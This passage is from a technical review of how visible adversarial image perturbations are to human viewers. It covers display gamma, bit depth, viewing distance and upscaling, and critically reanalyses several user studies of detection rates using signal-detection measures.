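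The third version changes almost 70 times as many pixels as the first, so L0 ranks the two in the wrong order. The second and third change the same share of pixels but look quite different. In other examples from ImageNet, changes within a uniform limit of 0.05, or about 13 code values, left visible marks on plain backgrounds. Croce and Hein note that people can easily spot almost any variation in areas such as the sky.

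Croce and Hein's local limit is zero wherever a colour channel does not vary, and it also restricts changes along straight horizontal and vertical edges, where a changed pixel would stand out. Elsewhere it grows with the pixel's value and with the variation around it, much like the two terms of a just-noticeable difference map. But they judged visibility from their own printed examples and did not test it with other people.

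Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, did run a user study. They chose 80 ImageNet photographs and made two adversarial versions of each, one with changes across the whole picture and one with changes only in visually complex regions. Each of the 35 participants saw 240 pairs in random order:

- 80 pairs in which both pictures were the original
- 80 pairs of an original and a version with changes everywhere
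- 80 pairs of an original and a version with changes only in complex regions

Participants saw each pair side by side for five seconds, then clicked "Identical" or "Different". They chose "Identical" for more than half of the pairs with changes in complex regions and for less than half of those with changes everywhere. The difference was very large, with an effect size of about 2.29 standard deviations. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs as identical, so a general tendency to click "Identical" or "Different" cannot explain the difference.

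The changes were also not small. Göpfert and colleagues set no effective cap on the pixel norm and continued each attack until the classifier assigned 99% confidence to a wrong class. An attack confined to part of the image generally has to change the pixels there more to reach that confidence. Moving the changes therefore made them harder to see even though many individual pixels probably changed more.

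However, some participants noticed some of the hidden changes, so Göpfert and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people did not perceive them at all. They argue partly from the fact that participants called the pairs with hidden changes identical more than half the time. But someone who could see no difference would call those pairs identical about as often as the truly identical pairs, which was almost always. In the study's own test, participants did so significantly less often. Göpfert and colleagues also acknowledge that faint traces remained around strong edges.

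### Patterns that line up with the image

Researchers have mostly measured masking with noise, gratings and compression errors, and it is unclear how well the results apply to adversarial patterns. Even for familiar distortions, visibility is harder to predict in photographs than in laboratory patterns. *HDR-VDP-2*, by Mantiuk, Kim and colleagues, describes a model that estimates the probability that an average viewer will notice a difference at each point in an image. HDR-VDP's *About the data set* lists tests of noise, gratings, blur and JPEG errors on small areas of photographs, including sky, rock, grass and faces. For these tests, HDR-VDP gives a figure of 5.3 decibels, apparently the model's typical error, which is a factor of about 1.8 in contrast. For a classic experiment with gratings, the figure is 2 decibels, a factor of about 1.3.

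Fitting a model to more photographs does not necessarily make it better at predicting masking. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a model with divisive normalisation that was tuned to match people's opinions in a large image-quality dataset but failed to reproduce basic masking of one pattern by a different one. Such effects may be too rare in the dataset for the model to learn them.

An adversarial pattern may also follow the edges in a photograph or cut across them. In *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images*, Rideaux, West and colleagues (2022) added small edge-like patterns to photographs of objects. Observers were best at detecting patterns that resembled the structure beneath them, contrary to the idea that similarity hides a target. A second experiment showed that phase, the position of the light and dark parts, was responsible. Changing only the phase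 could make the same pattern easily visible or undetectable. The first experiment had just three observers, all co-authors, who tested themselves at home during a lockdown.

Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of phase under controlled conditions, also with three observers. For a given phase relationship, a background with frequencies and orientations similar to the target's still made the target harder to see. But thresholds were lower when the target's light and dark bars lined up with the background's, and higher when they were reversed. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with a model that included slight uncertainty about the target's exact position.

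A perturbation that strengthens the edges in a photograph may be easier to notice than one that weakens them by the same amount, because reversing a perturbation's sign changes its phase. The two have the same Lp norm and the same limits in Chou and Li's map, since neither method depends on whether a pixel gets lighter or darker.

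## Display gamma, bit depth, viewing distance and upscaling

A perturbation budget limits how much the pixel values in an image file can change, but what reaches the eye also depends on the screen, the room, the viewer's distance and how much the software enlarges the picture. Any claim about how visible changes are under a budget such as 8/255 therefore needs to state these conditions.

### From code values to light

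Screens do not emit light in proportion to code values. Most images on computers follow sRGB, a standard that links the two. To find how much light a code value produces, divide it by 255 to get v, then calculate:

- v / 12.92, if v is 0.04045 or less
- ((v + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, if v is larger

The sRGB curve converts code values to light, expressed as a share of the screen's maximum. Code value 128, for example, is halfway up the scale but produces only about 22% of the maximum light. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* gives the inverse curve, from light to code values. In *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996) designed the curve to stay close to a power law with an exponent, called gamma, of 2.2. Tests of many monitors had found an average exponent of 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

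This makes most perturbations stronger than their code values suggest. An earlier example had pixels alternating between 136 and 120, and put their contrast at about 6% on the assumption that light is proportional to code value. On an sRGB screen it is about 13%. Away from black, the contrast is roughly 2.2 times the change divided by the starting code value, so the same ±8 produces less contrast in bright areas:

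| Starting code value | Light from the two pixels, as a share of white | Contrast, dark room | With reflections of 1% of white | With reflections of 5% of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.24% and 0.91% | 58% | 21% | 6% |
| 128 | 18.8% and 24.6% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| 240 | 80.7% and 93.9% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.1% |

The last two columns add room light reflected off the screen. This light brightens both pixels equally, so the difference between them stays the same but becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Stokes and colleagues assumed reflections of 1% of white in a dim room and 5% in a typical office. Turning on the office lights cuts the contrast of this perturbation almost tenfold in shadows and hardly affects it elsewhere. The screen's own black also emits a little light. The International Color Consortium lists 0.2 candelas per square metre for black and 80 for white, and that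 black level alone would lower the 58% to about 40%.

People need more contrast to see a change in dim light, which counteracts the high contrast in shadows. Kim, Azimi and Mantiuk (2020), in *Perceptually motivated model for predicting banding artefacts in high-dynamic range images*, measured the contrast at which people notice false steps in a smooth gradient. This threshold was highest at 0.1 candelas per square metre, fell as the light increased to 100, and then stayed level up to 10,000. On a screen whose white is 80 candelas per square metre, code value 16 produces about 0.4 and code value 128 about 17. Whether a change is easier to see in shadows therefore depends on how bright the screen is and how much light it reflects.

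The table also applies only when red, green and blue change together. On an sRGB screen, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. Applying ±8 to one channel of a mid-grey area gives the same norms whichever channel is changed. It alters the colour and produces a luminance contrast of about 10% for green, 3% for red and 1% for blue.

The threshold of about 5.6 code values given earlier for a grating of 20 cycles per degree comes from Deng and Karam's formula, which treats luminance as proportional to code value. Near mid-grey, an sRGB screen's gamma makes the same change produce about 2.2 times as much contrast, so the threshold would be nearer 2.6 code values, and a grating at 4/255 would be above it instead of below. Mid-grey is also darker on an sRGB screen than their calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold somewhat.

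### Changes too small to save

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that a classifier should ignore differences too small for an 8-bit file to record. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) instead conclude that people cannot see such differences. They describe the well-known panda perturbation as imperceptible because it is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range and so cannot be stored in an 8-bit PNG file.

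The reasoning holds when saving the file removes the change, because the saved image is then identical to the original. But rounding to the nearest whole number removes only changes smaller than half a code value, and it enlarges those between a half and one. The panda perturbation was about 0.89 code values if the model's inputs ran from −1 to 1. Rounding would turn it into a change of 1, so the saved image would differ from the original slightly more than the perturbed image did before saving.

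When rounding removes a perturbation, the attack fails. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) compared the success of 20 open-source attack tools before and after converting their results to whole code values. Fourteen tools did worse after the conversion. For eight of them the gap in success rate was more than 50%, and in some cases the rate fell from 100% to 10%. Changing the settings fixed the problem completely for only one tool, the fast gradient sign method.

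Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to do only slight damage. Unlike many others, they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding, and they could repair a weakened attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They noted that rounding rarely matters for the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, or about 26 code values, but that they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations.

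Rounding is a weak defence, however. Bu and colleagues built an attack that searches only among whole code values, and it succeeded almost every time. The attacks lost to rounding had never produced a valid image. A perturbation that exists only as fractions of a code value is invisible because no ordinary image file contains it, so its invisibility is not evidence about human eyesight.

### When one code value is visible

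Going from code value 127 to 128 increases the light from an sRGB screen by about 1.7%. A pattern that alternates between 127 and 129, a change of ±1 around 128, also has a contrast of about 1.7%. An observer with a peak contrast sensitivity of 200 can detect a contrast of 0.5% at the best spatial frequency. For that person, the smallest change an 8-bit file can store could be more than three times the detection threshold.

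People who measure eyesight regularly run into the limits of 8-bit depth. *Light Scattering by Vitreous of Humans With Vision Degrading Myodesopsia From Floaters*, a clinical study, notes that normal contrast sensitivity is typically better than an 8-bit screen can test. HDR-VDP's documentation shows the ModelFest patterns at ten times their threshold, but the 8-bit files still produce visible bands that were not in the original experiment.

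Banding is the most familiar example of a visible difference of one code value. In a photograph of a clear evening sky, the brightness changes so gradually that many neighbouring pixels round to the same code value. The smooth gradient becomes a series of flat bands, each one code value from the next, and people can see the edges between them.

Tandon, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *CAMBI*, studied banding in 8-bit versions of nine Netflix clips. They asked 23 viewers to rate how annoying it was, from 0 (unwatchable) to 100 (imperceptible), and the ratings covered most of the scale. Yet every version had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels. This standard measure of video quality depends only on the root-mean-square error, and 40 decibels corresponds to an error of about 2.6 code values. Across the 86 versions, the measure had a correlation of −0.27 with the ratings, so the videos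 with smaller errors tended to look slightly worse. The team's own measure, which looks for small steps in smooth areas and takes account of their spatial scale, had a correlation of −0.93. (It measures the amount of banding, so a negative correlation is what it should have.)

The viewers already knew what banding looked like, so other people might have found it less annoying. They also watched at home on laptops, with no control of the room light. Video compression can also make banding worse than rounding alone would. Still, the study shows that people can notice a small average error when it forms long edges across a smooth area.

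Rounding a smooth gradient to 8 bits is a perturbation that changes each value by at most half a code value, so its L-infinity norm is at most 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the 8/255 budget.

### Dithering and 10-bit displays

Dithering hides bands by adding a little noise before rounding. If the true value is 127.3, the software stores 128 for about 30% of the pixels and 127 for the rest. From far enough away, the eye blurs these pixels into a shade close to 127.3. *The challenges of developing a contrast-based video game for treatment of amblyopia* describes the method as equivalent to adding imperceptible pixel noise.

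Dithering makes the bands harder to see but increases the error. If the fractional parts of the true values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, ordinary rounding produces a root-mean-square error of √(1/12), or 0.29 code values. This simple form of dithering produces √(1/6), or 0.41, so the L2 norm rises by about 40%. The L-infinity norm, which is the largest error, rises from half a code value to nearly one.

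Laboratories also use dithering to show patterns weaker than one code value. The clinical test in the study of floaters averages light over blocks of 2×2 pixels, so raising one pixel by one code value brightens the block by about 0.4% at mid-grey. *Reducing luminance intensity can improve motion perception in noise* used a related method that makes an 8-bit screen appear to vary continuously in brightness. Its viewers sat two metres away, at 128 pixels per degree, so the individual pixels were very fine. An attacker could presumably also use dithering to store a broad, faint pattern that rounding would otherwise erase.

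Noise already in a photograph can also hide the steps between code values. *Content Aware Quantization* (2014) tested gradients with different amounts of noise, using a brightness scale designed for high-dynamic-range video. It reports that when the noise had a standard deviation of four steps on a 12-bit scale, 9 bits were enough to store the gradient without any visible difference. One 9-bit step is about eight 12-bit steps, so noise with a standard deviation of about half a step was enough to hide it. A change of one code value may therefore be visible in a clean computer-generated sky but not in a grainy photograph of a sky.

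A 10-bit display has 1,024 levels per channel instead of 256, so each step is about a quarter as large and changes the light by about 0.4% at mid-grey. Banding is much less of a problem if the file, the software and the screen all support 10 bits, but an 8-bit file still has 8-bit steps on a 10-bit screen. A budget of 8/255 corresponds to about 32 steps on the 10-bit scale instead of 8, but the change looks the same. Because the smallest change a file can store depends on its bit depth, it can't be treated as the limit of human vision.

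### Pixels per degree

At a distance of 60 centimetres, one degree of the visual field covers about 1.05 centimetres of the screen. A monitor with 96 pixels per inch has 37.8 pixels per centimetre, or about 40 pixels per degree at that distance. The finest pattern it can show alternates from one pixel to the next, so each cycle takes two pixels and the pattern has about 20 cycles per degree.

| Screen | Distance | Pixels per degree | Finest pattern, in cycles per degree |
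|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, 96 pixels per inch | 30 cm | 20 | 10 |
| Monitor, 96 pixels per inch | 60 cm | 40 | 20 |
| 13-inch iPad Pro (2024) | 35 cm | 65 | 32 |
| Phone, 460 pixels per inch | 30 cm | 95 | 47 |

Manufacturers have often treated 60 pixels per degree, a figure based on the standard eye chart, as the limit of human vision. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found a limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns. They moved a screen on rails towards or away from the observer to vary the resolution smoothly without resizing the image. Observers had to detect fine stripes in a two-interval forced-choice task.

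Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk's 2024 preprint reports results from 18 observers with an average age of about 25. The best of them reached about 120 pixels per degree. The average limit was 89 pixels per degree for red-green stripes and 53 for yellow-violet ones. Twelve of the observers also looked at text, and the results were similar to those for black-and-white stripes.

These limits apply to very strong patterns. The black-and-white stripes had a contrast of 96%, compared with about 13% for ±8 at mid-grey. Fainter patterns become invisible at a coarser scale. For an observer with a peak sensitivity of 200, the ModelFest formula from the section on contrast sensitivity gives a rough prediction that stripes with 96% contrast disappear at about 43 cycles per degree. If the stripes are one pixel wide, this is 85 pixels per degree, reasonably close to the measured 94. The formula predicts that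 stripes of ±8 disappear at about 28 cycles per degree, or 56 pixels per degree.

By this estimate, single-pixel stripes of ±8 would be visible on the monitor at 60 centimetres but not on the tablet or the phone. But phones usually enlarge images on web pages. If each image pixel covers 3×3 screen pixels, the phone shows only about 32 image pixels per degree, and the stripes should become visible. Zooming in by a further factor of four brings the stripes to about 4 cycles per degree, close to the scale that people see best.

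Moving away from a screen can make coarse perturbations easier to see. A striped pattern with 40 pixels per cycle has 1 cycle per degree at 60 centimetres from the monitor, which is coarser than the patterns people see best. At 120 centimetres it has 2 cycles per degree, and by the ModelFest formula people are about twice as sensitive to it, although the picture also looks smaller, which offsets some of the gain. Most adversarial perturbations mix fine and coarse patterns, so stepping back can hide the fine parts while making the coarse parts more visible.

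### Enlarging a small image

CIFAR-10 images are a particular problem because they are so small. At 96 pixels per inch, a 32×32 image is about 8.5 millimetres wide, so anyone who wants people to judge these images is likely to enlarge them first.

The simplest way to upscale an image is to repeat each pixel so that it becomes a square block. Enlarging a 32×32 image eightfold this way gives 256×256 pixels, or nearly 7 centimetres across. Single-pixel stripes go from 20 cycles per degree to 2.5, which is close to where the eye is most sensitive to contrast. The perturbation's L-infinity norm stays the same, but its L2 norm becomes 8 times as large.

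The next table shows what this could mean for vertical stripes of ±1 and ±8 on plain mid-grey, for someone 60 centimetres from the monitor whose peak sensitivity is again 200:

| Enlargement | Cycles per degree | Contrast needed | ±1, relative to threshold | ±8, relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4.5% | 0.4 times | 3 times |
| 2 times | 10 | 1.2% | 1.5 times | 12 times |
| 4 times | 5 | 0.6% | 2.9 times | 23 times |
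| 8 times | 2.5 | 0.5% | 3.2 times | 25 times |
| 16 times | 1.25 | 1.0% | 1.7 times | 13 times |

A change of ±1 is below the visibility threshold at the original size and about three times the threshold when the image is eight times as wide. The classifier receives the same 32×32 image in both cases. Two studies of the same budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its visibility if one shows people enlarged images and the other shows the images at their original size.

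The figures are only estimates. The formula assumes patches of a fixed size, but an enlarged pattern covers more of the visual field, which makes it easier to see. The fall at 16 times is probably too steep, because the sharp edges of large blocks contain finer frequencies. In a real photograph, masking would raise all the thresholds.

Most image viewers enlarge pictures by smooth interpolation, which in its simplest form fills the gap between neighbouring pixels with a straight ramp. Enlarging the ±8 stripes eightfold this way lowers the largest change from 8 code values to 7 and multiplies the L2 norm by about 4.6, compared with 8 for repeated pixels. The stripes still have 2.5 cycles per degree and keep a little over 60% of the strength they have with repeated pixels, so they remain far above the visibility threshold. But they look like soft waves instead of hard-edged bars, and the photograph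 beneath them is blurred too.

The choice of method therefore changes what the observer sees. According to the 2024 preprint, resizing an image by a factor that isn't a whole number alters its frequency content, so the experimenters moved the screen instead.

### Measurements under different viewing conditions

In *Predicting visible image differences under varying display brightness and viewing distance*, Ye, Wolski and Mantiuk (2019) tested the effects of brightness and distance. They showed 46 observers original and distorted images side by side and asked them to paint over every difference they could see. The distortions included noise and errors from compression and computer graphics. The screen's maximum brightness was either 10 candelas per square metre, like a dimmed phone, or about 220, like an ordinary monitor. Observers sat either 86 centimetres away (about 60 pixels per degree)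 or 40 centimetres away (about 30 pixels per degree).

People saw more of the distortions when the screen was brighter and when they sat closer. Ye and colleagues did not alternate the two images in the same place, which avoided the flicker in Sen and colleagues' experiment. Real screens vary more in brightness than Ye and colleagues tested. They note that some phones can go from 3 to 900 candelas per square metre.

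Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, used nearly the same four conditions to measure thresholds for image compression. They tested 19 observers on 20 photographs, half compressed with JPEG and half with WebP. Observers saw three copies of the original and one compressed version, and had to click on the compressed one. For each photograph, the researchers estimated the lowest quality setting at which no more than 25% of people would notice the compression.

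The bright screen at the shorter distance generally required the highest quality, and the dim screen at the longer distance the lowest. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, though this may be partly because brightness varied by a factor of 22 and distance by only a factor of 2.

The effect of dimming the screen differed from one photograph to another. It was small for photographs in which observers had mostly found the errors in bright, smooth areas, where there was still enough light for Weber's law to hold. For others it was large. A simple conversion factor, such as halving the budget for bright screens, would therefore be unreliable, because the right factor would depend on the picture. Compression errors differ from adversarial perturbations, but there is no obvious reason why adversarial ones would be simpler.

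### What a study of visibility needs to report

A claim that people can or cannot see changes within a budget needs enough information for someone else to reconstruct the light that reached the observer:

- The luminance of the screen's white and black, and the curve that relates code values to light.
- The level of room light, and whether the screen reflected it.
- The bit depth of the files and the display, and any dithering.
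- The viewing distance, how the researchers kept it constant, and the number of pixels per degree.
- The size of the image on the screen, the method of enlargement, and whether people could zoom in.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues report most of their viewing conditions, including the model of their 27-inch monitor. Observers used a chin rest 80 or 40 centimetres from the screen, in a room lit at about 10 lux. The images appeared at the screen's native resolution without enlargement, and the researchers checked that the screen followed the sRGB curve. Studies of adversarial images can report similar details. Elsayed and colleagues give the model of their screen, a viewing distance of 61 centimetres, a dimmed room, and an image size of 15.24 centimetres, or 14.2 degrees of visual angle.

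Even a full description covers only the conditions tested. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* measured 18 thresholds per observer to cover just two bar widths at three grey levels and three luminance settings.

Researchers have less control in online studies because participants use their own screens, but they can still fix the size of the image and ask people to sit at a certain distance. One illustration in the 2024 preprint comes with instructions to enlarge it until a marked rectangle is the size of a credit card, then view it from 50 centimetres. This sets the visual angle on any screen, but not the brightness, reflections or resizing method.

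## How often people detect adversarial perturbations

At a budget of 8/255, people detected 27% of the adversarial images in one study, 39% in another and more than 80% in a third. All three studies asked people directly whether they saw a change, but they differed in what participants could compare the image with, how much time they had and which attacks produced the perturbations. Participants may also have differed in how sure they needed to be before reporting a change, which affects these percentages even when people can see equally well.

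### Two pictures, one second each

Laidlaw and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to test seven kinds of attack, each at three budgets. Participants saw an ImageNet photograph and its adversarial version in random order, for one second each, and said whether they were the same or different. A blank screen appeared for a quarter of a second between the two images, which avoided the flicker in Sen and colleagues' experiment. Other trials showed the same picture twice, and participants called 4.1% of these pairs different.

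The next table gives the results for the two pixel norms. The L2 budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale, where 2,400 allows a root-mean-square change of about 6.2 code values in a 224×224 image. The last two columns are calculated from the 4.1% false-alarm rate, using the formulas in the first section.

| Budget | Pairs called different | d′ | Equivalent score in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 7% | 0.3 | 57% |
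| L-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 0.5 | 64% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 39% | 1.5 | 85% |
| L2, 600 | 8% | 0.3 | 59% |
| L2, 1,200 | 12% | 0.6 | 65% |
| L2, 2,400 | 51% | 1.8 | 89% |

It is tempting to read 39% as "mostly invisible", since people missed the change in 61% of pairs. But they also rarely reported a change that wasn't there, which suggests that they were cautious. At 8/255, the sensitivity index is

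d′ = z(0.39) − z(0.041) = −0.28 + 1.74 = 1.46

An observer with this sensitivity who had to pick the altered picture from two would be right about 85% of the time. ModelFest set its detection threshold at 84% correct, so by its standard the typical L-infinity perturbation at 8/255 was roughly at the threshold. An equally sensitive but less cautious person would have reported many more of these perturbations.

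This calculation uses the simplest model, which treats each pair as a single piece of evidence for or against a change. If people instead compare separate impressions of the two pictures, each impression adds noise. The same answers would then imply greater sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.1 at 4/255 and 2.5 at 8/255. The figure of 1.5 is therefore a cautious estimate.

Both models assume that all the perturbations at a given budget are equally visible, which is unlikely given how much masking varies between photographs. The 39% could also arise if 36% of the perturbations were obvious to everyone and the rest were invisible, with people mistakenly calling 4.1% of the invisible ones different. Visibility probably does vary between perturbations, but less sharply than that. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs, or five for each pair, which is too few to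 measure the visibility of any one perturbation. They have published the judgements, though, so other researchers could check how much visibility varied between pairs.

They also report about 1,000 judgements for each attack at each budget, but 14,000 judgements divided among 21 combinations is only about 670 each. At that sample size, the 7% at 2/255 has a margin of error of at least 2 percentage points and is only slightly above the false-alarm rate. Perturbations at 2/255 were very hard to see under these conditions, and those at 4/255 were not much easier.

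These results only partly support the claim, quoted in the first section, that the usual L2 and L-infinity limits are "near subsets" of the set of imperceptible perturbations. The claim is reasonable for the two smaller budgets in each norm but hard to defend for the largest ones, including 8/255. Doubling the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the attack's success rate only from 44.3% to 55.7%, but it more than tripled the share of pairs that people called different.

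Some other kinds of change were easier to notice at the budgets tested. At the largest settings, people called 75% of recoloured pictures different, and 51% of pictures altered by an attack on the data that JPEG compression stores. The figure was 37% for an attack that shifts pixels slightly, about the same as for L-infinity at 8/255.

### One picture at a time

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 people recruited through the online service Prolific looked at photographs of birds and judged whether each one was perturbed, without a second picture to compare it with. Beforehand, they saw two worked examples. The first paired an unaltered picture with one perturbed at 8/255, and the second used 1/255 to show how hard the task could be.

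Each person then judged 50 images of 224×224 pixels, which showed ten birds in five versions each, one unaltered and four perturbed with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They identified almost none of the perturbed images at 1/255, more than half at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

Participants did not see the original beside each image, but they saw every bird five times, so some may have remembered a cleaner version. Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, and anyone who noticed this had good reason to answer "perturbed" when unsure, which would raise both hits and false alarms. Perturbations may also have been easier to see because the photographs were of birds, which often appear against a blurred background or plain sky with little texture to hide a perturbation.

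The third study comes from research on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people 25 perturbed and 25 unaltered images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". In the test at 8/255, participants flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images and 6.9% of the clean ones. In the test at 16/255, they flagged 42% of the perturbed images and 2% of the clean ones. These figures are averages over ten groups of users, but the paper does not give the group sizes.

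The three studies compare as follows:

| | Laidlaw and colleagues | Redgrave and Czajka | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Same or different | Perturbed or not | Perturbed or clean |
| Reference image | Original, shown before or after | None alongside, but every bird appeared five times | None |
| Viewing time | 1 second per picture | No limit reported | No limit reported |
| Practice | None reported | Two worked examples | None reported |
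| Image size | Not reported | 224×224 | Not reported |
| Model attacked | Classifiers trained to resist the attack | Two common classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 | Vision-language models, through stand-in models |
| Hits at 4/255 | 11% | Over 50% | Not tested |
| Hits at 8/255 | 39% | Over 80% | 27.4% |
| Hits at 16/255 | Not tested | Not tested | 42% |
| False alarms | 4.1% | Shown only in a graph | 6.9% at 8/255, 2% at 16/255 |

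### Hit rates depend on caution

Zhao and colleagues point out that participants missed 58% of the perturbed images at 16/255 even though they were looking for perturbations. But these participants were very reluctant to flag images. They wrongly flagged only 2% of the 25 clean images in each test, or about one image for every two participants. With 42% hits and 2% false alarms, d′ is about 1.9, which is higher than in the same/different study at 8/255.

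One way to compare the results is to ask how many perturbations each set of observers would have reported if they had all been equally willing to say yes. Suppose everyone accepted a false-alarm rate of 20%, and their sensitivity stayed the same:

| Study and budget | Actual hits | d′ | Hits with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues, 4/255 | 11% | 0.5 | 37% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, 8/255 | 39% | 1.5 | 73% |
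| Zhao and colleagues, 8/255 | 27.4% | 0.9 | 52% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 16/255 | 42% | 1.9 | 84% |

A difference in false-alarm rates could also account for much of the gap between 39% and 80%. Someone with a d′ of 1.46, as in the same/different study, would flag 80% of the perturbed images if they also flagged 27% of the unaltered ones. If the participants who judged birds had a false-alarm rate near 27%, they were no better at seeing perturbations than the people on Mechanical Turk.

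Their false-alarm rate was probably lower than that, because people are unlikely to flag unaltered images more often than images at 1/255, and they missed almost all of those. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, their d′ at 8/255 would be at least 2.1. The participants in the two studies therefore probably differed in sensitivity as well as caution. Worked examples could explain some of the difference in sensitivity, because they teach people what adversarial noise looks like. The extra time could also explain some of it, since a person with only one second may never look at the patch of sky where the noise is easiest to see.

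Some people are more willing than others to report a change. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) reports a survey in which 127 people rated how altered each image looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). Participants who did not know what an adversarial example was gave higher ratings to every type of image, including the unaltered ones. Without the unaltered images, the researchers might have concluded that these participants were better at detecting changes.

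### When "the same" is never correct

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* illustrates a different problem with counting correct answers.

The paper describes noise that people can add to photographs of themselves to stop others from training an image generator to imitate them. In its user study, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports the judgements of 26 volunteers, who saw an original and a perturbed face photograph side by side. They could answer that the first was perturbed, that the second was, or that both were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each budget:

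| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

The paper treats 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers, and concludes that people could not see the perturbations at 4/255. But every pair contained a perturbed picture, so "both the same" was always wrong, and a volunteer who never saw a difference and said so each time would have scored 0%.

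Volunteers correctly identified the perturbed picture 35% of the time, but whether this shows any detection depends on their other answers, which the paper does not break down. If they chose the wrong picture 35% of the time and "the same" 30% of the time, they did no better than chance when they chose a picture. If they chose the wrong picture only 5% of the time and "the same" 60% of the time, they were right in seven out of eight cases when they chose a picture, which would be strong evidence that they could see some of the perturbations.

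The paper also reports three z-scores, −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23, which are close to what the function z gives for the three percentages in the table, so they largely repeat the same result on another scale. It offers the negative score at 4/255 as confirmation, but that score is negative simply because 35% is less than half.

The results at the larger budgets are easier to interpret. At 8/255, volunteers would presumably have scored at least 60.8% if they had been forced to pick one of the two pictures. If all the wrong answers were "the same", and half of those had become correct guesses, they would have scored about 80%. That puts d′ between 0.4 and 1.2. At 16/255, the same calculation gives a d′ between 1.7 and 2.2, which is close to the result for the attack on vision-language models at that budget.

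### Different attacks at the same budget

The survey by Panebianco et al. used a single L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 code values, for four attacks. All four work by sending many images to a model and observing its answers. The share of ratings that were either "not altered" or "slightly visible" was very different for each:

| Attack | Rated 0 or 1 |
|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, which adds cosine patterns | 82% |
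| ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack | 63% |
| SimBA, which changes single pixels | 27% |
| Square Attack, which changes square blocks | 9% |

More than half of the participants rated the images from the last two attacks "very much visible". The survey counts "slightly visible" as a success for the attacker, so these figures can include images whose perturbations participants noticed. They still show that the same budget can produce perturbations that most people barely notice and others that almost everyone sees.

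ECLIPSE blurs the information that guides its changes to an image, partly to make the changes harder for automatic detectors to find. In a side-by-side comparison, more than half of the participants found the changes more visible with this blurring than without it. This may be because blurring tends to produce coarser patterns, which people generally see better than pixel-sized noise.

Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were.

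| Attack | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

These percentages show how conspicuous the attacks were relative to one another, not how often people would detect them. Each participant had to choose exactly half of the images, so the four percentages must average 50%, however visible the perturbations were. A score of 30% means that an attack was less conspicuous than its competitors. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack with something much subtler, the scores for the other three would have risen without any change to their images. The experiment is still good evidence that the attacks differ in visibility at 16/255.

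Such differences may arise partly because attacks fill the budget with different kinds of pattern. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Transfer Attack* that attacks that adjust pixels directly often produce fine, texture-like noise. Their attack instead adjusts a compressed version of the image and converts the result back to pixels, which gives smoother and coarser changes. It has a target budget of 16/255, which it can exceed at a penalty.

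Attacks also differ in how much of their budget they use. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran ten attacks on classifiers and measured the resulting changes. With the same budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method produced a mean squared error of 59.2 (a root-mean-square change of 7.7 code values), and projected gradient descent produced 35.1 (5.9 code values). The root-mean-square change was therefore about 30% larger with the fast gradient sign method.

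The visibility of a perturbation can also depend on the model under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked classifiers that had been adversarially trained against the same attack. Such classifiers resist much of the fine noise that fools ordinary ones, so attacks on them tend to make broader changes that follow the shapes in the picture. These changes may be easier or harder to see than noise, depending on the photograph. The 39% at 8/255 might have been quite different for attacks on ordinary classifiers, even with the same people and task.

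### Who might be looking

A same/different or side-by-side task represents an inspector who has the original image. This is the hardest test for an attacker trying to make an invisible change, because the inspector can notice a difference that would not look strange by itself, such as a slightly darker wall. But someone with both files could subtract one from the other on a computer, which would reveal even a change of one code value. The task is therefore more useful for measuring what people can see than for predicting how a real inspection would go.

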